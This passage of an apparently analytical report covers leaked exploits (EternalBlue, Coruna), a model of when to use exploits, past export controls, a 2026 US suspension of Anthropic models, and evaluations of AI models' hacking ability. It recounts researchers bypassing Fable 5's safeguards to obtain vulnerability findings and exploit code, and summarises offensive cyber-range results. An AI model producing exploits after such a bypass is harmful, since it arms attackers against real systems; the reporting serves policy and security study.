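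Buckeye's exploit needed a second flaw in Windows, and the group supplied its own, one that the leaked NSA tools did not use. Microsoft patched that flaw only in March 2019, after Symantec reported it. If the traffic theory is right, Buckeye resembled Khariton's group of Soviet bomb designers, who had the American design but still had to be able to check and build it.

The Shadow Brokers spread the tools much more widely. They published samples in August 2016, offered the rest to the highest bidder and released a final large collection in April 2017. The public still does not know who they were or how they got the tools. According to The Washington Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited 31 days before the tool was released. Without that warning, criminals would have received a zero-day that worked on most of the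 world's Windows computers.

Many owners had still not installed the patch when WannaCry appeared, 59 days after the patch came out. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals and surgeries had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped the outbreak within hours by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

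NotPetya did more damage six weeks later. It first spread through a Ukrainian accounting program and then reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. Western governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya could also spread without the NSA's exploits, even to patched computers, so only part of its damage can be attributed to the leak.

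The NSA had been right that the flaw was hard to find, since no outsider is known to have reported it in more than five years. "Nobody but us" failed because the agency could not keep its own tools secret. Its defenders can reply that years of intelligence were very valuable and that a patch was available before either attack. The benefits are still classified, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the damage. The point about the patch is only partly convincing, because large organisations often take months to update old machines, which made the delay predictable. In November 2017 the White House published the rules by which American agencies decide whether to report a vulnerability. Under these rules, agencies are to consider how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw or learn of it in some other way.

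### An insider at a defence contractor

The NSA also buys exploits, and its suppliers can lose them too. In October 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components from the American defence contractor where he was general manager. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identifies the employer as Trenchant, a subsidiary of L3Harris that develops hacking tools. Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, 2025). He used his access to the contractor's secure network to take the components between about 2022 and 2025. An employee with similar access at an AI company might be able to copy a model's weights.

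The tools were meant only for the American government and selected allies. Williams sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it supplies buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. On 24 February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the contractor's loss as $35 million, and a prosecutor said Williams sold the tools for up to $4 million. If both figures are right, the price was at most about a ninth of the loss.

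The contracts also promised Williams regular payments for "follow-on support". This suggests the buyer expected to need help with the tools after delivery, perhaps because software updates can stop an exploit from working. The buyer of a stolen exploit may therefore still depend on someone who understands it.

The American government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its head, Sergey Zelenyuk, on the day of the sentencing. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, this was the first use of an American law that allows sanctions for trade secret theft. The Treasury said the broker had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (Nextgov, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm*, 2026). Prosecutors had said in October that the buyers had probably used them against many victims. The sanctions may make it harder for Operation Zero to do business, but they cannot get the exploits back.

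### An iPhone exploit kit with three users

A few days after the sentencing, Google described an exploit kit that had passed from spies to criminals within a year. The kit, called Coruna, contained 23 exploits for iPhones running versions of Apple's iOS system released between September 2019 and December 2023. A victim only had to open a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces three users during 2025:

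- In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of the kit against carefully chosen targets.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on a large number of fake finance and gambling sites, against anyone with a vulnerable iPhone.

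The criminals' version searched phones for bank details and the passwords to cryptocurrency wallets. On one site they left a test version of the kit that exposed all of its exploits and their internal names, which is how Google learned the kit's name.

Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. The kit's origin is also uncertain. The mobile security company iVerify saw similarities to tools from groups affiliated with the American government, according to The Hacker News (2026). Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant, the division Williams worked for, had built at least part of Coruna, in a report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, wrote that a Trenchant employee seemed to have sold the kit to the Russian government. The dates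 would fit, since Williams was selling exploits from 2022 and Google saw the suspected Russian group with Coruna in 2025. But the Justice Department did not name the stolen tools when it announced his plea and sentence, and Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* points out that the route of the leak remains unclear.

Coruna was already out of date when Google first saw it. All three of its users had an exploit for a flaw that Apple had patched 13 months earlier, in January 2024. Phones with the latest software were safe from the kit, but enough people had not updated theirs for criminals to profit from it.

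Coruna remained profitable in 2026, alongside a second kit called DarkSword, which attacks somewhat newer versions of iOS. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes one criminal operation that bought online advertisements and infected people who tapped on them, using kits from these two families. Between May and November it used more than 480 web domains and targeted people in over 47 countries. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that iVerify found about one infection per 1,000 free checks by consumers. The rate among all iPhone owners may well be lower, because people who suspect an infection are more likely to run a check. Criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about three quarters of all the infections iVerify detected.

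On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp said it would soon require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update to keep using the service. It did not name the kits behind the attacks, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) identifies Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause. By then Apple's patch for the flaw that all three users of Coruna had exploited was almost three years old.

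### When to use an exploit

Holders who know that they may lose an exploit have to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, describe this choice with a simple model. Using an exploit may reveal it, but if its holder waits, someone else may find the flaw and get it patched first. The model contains four quantities:

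- $P$, or persistence, is the chance that an unused exploit still works in the next period, here a year.
- $S$, or stealth, is the chance that a used exploit still works a year later.
- $w$, the discount factor, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. If $w$ is 0.9, the holder would accept 90 dollars now instead of 100 next year.
- $V$ is the value of having a working exploit at the start of a year, before the holder knows what that year will bring.

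Each year the holder learns the current stakes $s$, meaning how much it would gain by using the exploit now. It does not know the future stakes, only how likely different levels are. If it uses the exploit, it gets $s$ now and an expected future value of $wSV$. If it waits, it gets nothing now and an expected future value of $wPV$. It should therefore use the exploit when the stakes exceed

$$T = w(P - S)V$$

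For example, suppose that the stakes can be anything between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The holder then uses the exploit in a share $1-T$ of years, when the stakes average $(1+T)/2$, and waits in the others. The exploit's value is

$$V = (1-T)\left(\frac{1+T}{2} + wSV\right) + T\,wPV$$

With $w = 0.9$, $S = 0.3$ and $P = 0.9$, the two equations give a value of about 0.82 and a threshold of about 0.44, so the holder lets about 44 per cent of opportunities pass. If others are more likely to find the flaw and $P$ drops to 0.5, the value falls to about 0.70 and the threshold to about 0.13. The holder then lets only about 13 per cent of opportunities pass, because it may not have the exploit next year.

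Faster rediscovery would probably also make used exploits fail sooner. If $S$ falls in the same proportion as $P$, to 0.17, the threshold is about 0.18 instead of 0.13, so the holder should still act much earlier than before. Axelrod and Iliev applied this reasoning to the growing trade in zero-days. As more people search for flaws, each exploit becomes less likely to last, so holders use it sooner and pay less for it. AI models that find flaws should have the same effect. If others rediscovered flaws at 20 per cent a month, the illustrative rate used earlier for AI, only about 7 per cent of exploits would survive a year and the threshold would be 0.03 or lower.

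When to use an exploit also depends on who holds it. For a state, an exploit may be worth far more in a war than in an ordinary year of spying, and the rarer and larger such occasions are, the more reason the state has to wait. A thief who steals card numbers earns about the same every week and should use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible. Coruna's users roughly fit this pattern, with spies attacking selected people and criminals attacking anyone they could.

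Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet depended on four zero-days. If each had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance of all four lasting was only 66 per cent, which was a reason to use Stuxnet soon. Its makers also designed it to hide, and it went undetected for 17 months. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, which probably delayed Iran by around six months.

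Their counterexample is a trade embargo. In September 2010 China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, stopped selling them to Japan during a dispute over a detained ship's captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other buyers then invested in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the embargo for something more important. Events in 2025 count against that conclusion, because China restricted rare-earth exports again and some foreign car factories had to halt production. The 2010 embargo had alerted buyers, but 15 years later they still had not found enough other suppliers.

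The example shows how hard $S$ is to estimate, even for a well-informed observer. The model is also easy to fit after the event. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China used its hacking tools in routine espionage because it expected either that the tools would not last long or that victims would not notice. Either assumption would explain the behaviour, and they have no independent measurement of either.

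### What the model leaves out

$P$ and $S$ measure whether an exploit still works, but not whether anyone else has it. The NSA's Windows tools would have scored well in 2016 because they had worked for years and no patch existed, but Buckeye was already using some of them against its own targets.

The basic model also has no separate term for the harm that a copy can do to the original holder, although Axelrod and Iliev say that estimates of the gain should include indirect losses. This harm was the main British objection to Window. If each use in the example also teaches rivals something that harms the holder by 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.44 to about 0.52 when $P$ is 0.9, and from 0.13 to about 0.28 when $P$ is 0.5. Faster rediscovery still favours earlier use, but a country with many vulnerable computers has more reason to hold back than one with few. A criminal group has almost no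 such reason because it has little to fear from imitators.

In the model an exploit either works or does not, but owners install patches at different speeds, and some vulnerabilities have no patch to install. In one study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30 per cent of published vulnerabilities still had none after a month. An exploit that is useless against a careful ministry can therefore still be worth a lot to someone who wants to rob the public. Its first owner, or whoever stole it, has a reason to sell it once the best targets have updated.

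Treating each exploit separately also hides the risk of losing many at once. Suppose an agency has 50 exploits, each with a 10 per cent chance of being lost within a year. If the losses are independent, the agency should expect to lose about five. If the 10 per cent is instead the chance that an insider copies the whole collection, the agency will lose none in most years but will occasionally lose all 50. The Shadow Brokers' release and Williams's thefts were closer to the second case, and several years without losses would have given little warning of either.

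A government can also report the flaw and get it patched, an option the model does not include. This would only destroy the exploit's value for a criminal, but it may be the best choice for an agency that is also responsible for its own country's computers, once a rival has the exploit too. The NSA's warning to Microsoft gave Windows users a month to prepare for the release of EternalBlue. But an agency can respond to a loss only if it notices it. There is no public sign that the NSA knew what Buckeye was doing in March 2016, and the patch for the flaw they had both been using came almost a year later.

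## Legal controls on machines, encryption, satellite signals and AI services

The NSA tried to keep its Windows exploits to itself through secrecy. Secrecy does not work for a product on public sale, so governments have instead used the law to ban exports, limit foreigners to a weaker version, or cut off access to a service.

### Textile machines and emigrants

From 1718 Britain banned skilled workers in several trades from taking their craft abroad, and from 1774 it banned the export of cotton machinery. Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered spinning mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. By 1784 a German merchant had a copy of the mill running near Düsseldorf, and he named the place Cromford.

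The Americans took longer. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, owned spinning machines of Arkwright's type, but nobody could get them to work properly. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a 21-year-old who had served his apprenticeship with a partner of Arkwright's, sailed for New York. He carried no drawings, which could have given him away. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt Brown's machinery from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and it was spinning cotton by water power.

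That was 19 years after Cromford, but the ban can explain only part of the delay, because for much of that time the Americans were fighting a war or short of money. Customs officers who searched ships for machines could not detect what a passenger had memorised. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and dropped the export ban in 1843. By then British machine makers were complaining that they had lost orders to foreign competitors because of the ban.

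### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s American law listed encryption products as munitions. A company that wanted to sell one abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. The methods were already public, since academics had published public-key encryption in the 1970s and the government had published DES. The rules mainly kept strong encryption out of finished products that ordinary people abroad would use, such as web browsers.

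From 1992, software makers could get quick approval if their software used keys of at most 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key. The table gives the time this would take at 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
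|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export limit) | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit edition to Americans and a 40-bit one to everybody else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the weaker edition in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Lotus, an office software company owned by IBM, tried a compromise in 1996. Its foreign customers got 64-bit keys, but the program sent 24 of the bits with each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The agency therefore had to search only 40 bits, while everyone else had to search all 64.

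### Ways around the rules

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Users posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Zimmermann's home-made cipher was weak, so the next major version used a better one designed in Switzerland. The US government investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

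The rules did not cover printed books. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained the source code of several ciphers, but it required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters then printed thousands of pages of the program's source code, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned them to make a copy without breaking the export rules.

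The White House tried a different approach with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls with an 80-bit key, but two government agencies each held half of the master key to every chip. With legal authority, the police could combine the halves and listen. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to the police, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994, Matt Blaze of Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until a false one passed, so that the call was still encrypted but the police could not find the key. This took about 65,536 attempts, or 42 minutes, on average, which was too slow for an ordinary phone call. The larger problem was that few customers, especially foreign ones, wanted a phone if American agencies held the keys.

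Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, also challenged the controls in court. He submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department in June 1992, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* recounts. The department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with him. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules "allow the government to restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review", according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before they could decide it, so the case left no binding appeal ruling on whether source code is protected speech.

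By then the government could also no longer credibly argue that DES was secure. Since the start of 1997 it had let companies export 56-bit encryption, such as DES, if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. That summer volunteers broke a DES message after about three months, using idle time on thousands of computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, which a foreign government could obviously afford.

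In September 1998 the US government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after one technical review. American companies had pressed hard for this, partly because their foreign competitors were growing in number. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers.

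### Readable traffic, and a bill in 2015

The government used encryption controls to keep strong encryption from becoming the default in products used worldwide. Its officials knew that a determined spy could get PGP, but most people, including most targets of surveillance, use whatever comes with the computer. On that reasoning, the controls kept traffic readable for years, though Woodward and Rogoyski count them as a failure. A committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government, accepted in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but recommended relaxing them step by step. The intelligence gained through the controls is still classified.

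Later experience suggests that the law was not the main reason so much traffic stayed readable. The encrypted share of pages loaded by Firefox users did not reach half until around the start of 2017, 17 years after the liberalisation. Website owners had been free to use strong encryption all that time, but mostly had not done so. The controls probably delayed determined users very little, and foreign users of ordinary browsers by about five years, counted from Netscape's first encrypted browser in late 1994.

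They also left something behind. The rules had capped the RSA keys used to set up a connection at 512 bits, a number of about 155 digits. American companies built this weak export mode into browsers and web servers so that the two editions could communicate, and many programs still contained it in 2015. That March, researchers published an attack on it called FREAK:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker on the same network changes the request so that it asks for the export mode.
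2. The server still supports that mode and replies with a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker splits the key into its two primes, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power, and can then read or alter the traffic.

More than a third of encrypted websites with trusted certificates initially accepted the export mode. The researchers demonstrated the attack by impersonating the NSA's website. Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It needed no browser bug because the weakness was in the protocol itself, and about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to it. Fifteen years after the export rules ended, the weakness they were meant to create for foreigners also exposed Americans.

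### A satellite signal made worse on purpose

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. From 1990 the United States deliberately added small timing errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths of a second makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 30 metres. Civilian users could rely on their position only to within about 100 metres, while American forces had receivers with keys that removed the error.

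In the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, American forces did not have enough military GPS receivers, so many soldiers used civilian ones. The government had to stop degrading the civilian signal for a time to help them.

Civilians also found a workaround, differential GPS. A coastal station's exact position is known, so it can compare its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance. If the signal makes a satellite seem 70 metres too far away, the station broadcasts that figure, and nearby ships subtract 70 metres from their own measurement. This reduced the error to a few metres, less than that of undegraded GPS. By 1996 the US Coast Guard was running such a network, spending government money to correct errors that the government itself was adding to the signal.

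President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000. The United States could still deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou.

The argument fits Galileo best. European governments depended on an ally's military system, and were not reassured when the Pentagon urged NATO members in 2001 not to build their own. But they also wanted contracts for their space industry. Russia and China needed navigation for their own missiles and would probably have built something whatever access the United States offered. The Soviet Union had launched its first GLONASS satellites in 1982, long before selective availability. In 2007 the United States announced that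 its next satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal, but the European programme went ahead. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016 and BeiDou became global in 2020. An ordinary smartphone can now use all four systems, so it could still find its position if GPS alone were switched off.

### Nineteen days in June 2026

Before 2025, the United States mostly applied export law to the chips that run AI. That year, the Biden administration extended it to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations took effect. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on new AI models explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

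A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, and that he threatened criminal penalties.

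The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to "the operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

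Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order did not keep anything in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence. A broader bypass might have exposed more of the model's abilities. Anthropic says nobody had found one, but it also considers a fully robust safeguard probably impossible, so the government's worry had some basis.

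On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

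After the shutdown, more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown was what "can happen with overreliance on certain models". President Macron of France used a G7 meeting to seek a way to give trusted partners access, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones, though lost customers are harder to document than complaints.

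Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A possible defence is that access might amount to handing over the technology if a foreign laboratory can copy Fable's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build an attack, but that would not easily justify a ban on every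 use of the model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. As in Bernstein's case, the government eased the restriction before a final ruling on the main question.

### Is access easier to control than an object?

Woodward and Rogoyski see the order as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted the machines and blueprints that companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. The 2026 order restricted the use of a program that never left its developer's servers. The distinction is useful but not quite as new as they suggest, since GPS was also a running service, and the US government controlled what foreigners got from it. The delays below are rough estimates.

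| Control | Main way round it | Delay to others | Main cost to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile bans | Workers who remembered the designs | At most 13 years in Germany and 19 in America | Lost sales of machines |
| Encryption rules | Internet copies, books, foreign products | Little for determined users, about 5 years for ordinary ones | Lost sales, weak software until 2015 |
| Degraded GPS | Differential GPS | A few years | A correction network, rival systems |
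| June 2026 order | Other AI models | 19 days without Fable 5 | Shutdown at home, doubts among allies |

A great advantage of controlling a service is that the controller can withdraw it after release. Britain could not recall Slater, and nobody could recall PGP, but Anthropic ended all use of Fable 5 in an evening. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a cloud service has none. That seems wrong about shutting off a service for everyone, because the servers were such a chokepoint. It is right about cutting off only foreigners, because users can disguise their location and an American can pass answers on to anyone.

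A developer can also forbid one use and permit the rest, which the publisher of a program like PGP cannot do once people have copies. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in December 2026 it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Such a rule applies regardless of nationality, so it avoids the problem that forced the worldwide shutdown in June, but it relies on filters to recognise the forbidden work.

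But a rival might also want the model's weights or the answers the service has already given. Those answers are ordinary text that anyone can copy. An exploit that Fable 5 wrote on 11 June would have worked just as well on 13 June, and a foreign agency that had stolen the weights could have kept using the model while law-abiding defenders abroad lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that open-weight models leave attackers with nearly the best capability when a dependent country's defenders lose access to the best models.

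The other limit is the quality of the substitutes. If a Canadian water company that checks its software with Fable 5 loses access and switches to GPT-5.5, it misses only the flaws that Fable would have found and GPT-5.5 does not. A hostile agency that loses access is in the same position, so cutting off either one sets it back by no more than the model's lead over the best alternative it can still use. To deny more than that, a government has to restrict all the leading models together, but American law does not reach a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

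Woodward and Rogoyski reply to such objections that even controls that fail do so slowly, and that going months without the best models does real harm when progress is fast. They are right if the substitutes are months behind. In December 2026, six months after Mythos 5 was released, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched it on the institute's new cyber ranges. A permanent ban on Mythos 5 would therefore have kept that level of skill from foreigners for at most about six months, unless it had also slowed Kimi's Chinese developer by depriving it of American models' answers to train on.

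Control over a service can therefore be faster and more complete than control over an object. But it has little effect once customers have a good substitute, and using it gives them a reason to find one. Europe needed about fifteen years and its own satellites to stop depending on GPS. Very few countries could build a leading AI model at any price, but a company that loses access to one can often switch to another within days.

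## How far followers trail the leaders in AI cyber capability

A government that cuts off its rivals' access to an AI model denies them only the model's lead over the best substitute. In 2026 several groups measured that lead for hacking, mostly by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. They usually gave both kinds the same tasks, found the earliest closed model that did about as well as the best open-weight one, and counted the months between the two releases.

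Open-weight models are the most important followers because once they match the leaders' capability, almost anyone can use it. When OpenAI approached Anthropic's level in spring 2026, criminals gained little, since both companies still controlled who could use their models.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of the lag. It relied partly on 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 needed one to three years of experience, 19 three to ten years, and 8 more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text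 that a model reads and writes, per attempt.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model at the time. At all four levels of difficulty, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two leading closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

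The institute also tested the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

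The institute's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore combines two measurements, 4 months on the short tasks and 7 on the long attack, and is not a margin of error. The institute trusts the short-task result more because it has many short tasks but only a few cyber ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

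The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

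An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on the range 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. If a model succeeds in one out of ten independent attempts on average, it has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. Repeated attempts would not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

### How large the jump of April 2026 was

GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026 and earlier. The largest jump came in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

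The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview had improved on short hacking challenges and much more on long attacks. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts by the end of April, so OpenAI appeared to have caught up within weeks.

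In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The research group Epoch AI later explained in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that some early comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version, while Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one on 7 April. OpenAI therefore probably needed longer to catch up than the estimate of about a month.

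Epoch AI built a single index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Being seven months ahead of trend means that, at the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived in November 2026, not that competitors are seven months behind. On the same index, Mythos Preview was about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though the two intervals overlap. Several older benchmarks did not show this difference because both models already scored close to the maximum.

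The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public test of this skill that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had.

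The security company AISLE went further and said that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already chosen the right piece of code, so this does not show that the small models could have found the flaws alone. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save people a lot of work, but the lead in finding flaws, unlike the lead in exploiting them, may have been small from the start.

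### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, three months after the April jump. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. CAISI (2026) reports the results, including those on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage they complete, from small steps such as crashing the program to the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program.

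| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 earned its 32 per cent entirely from partial progress and did not finish any exploits. But it completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so CAISI considered it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them.

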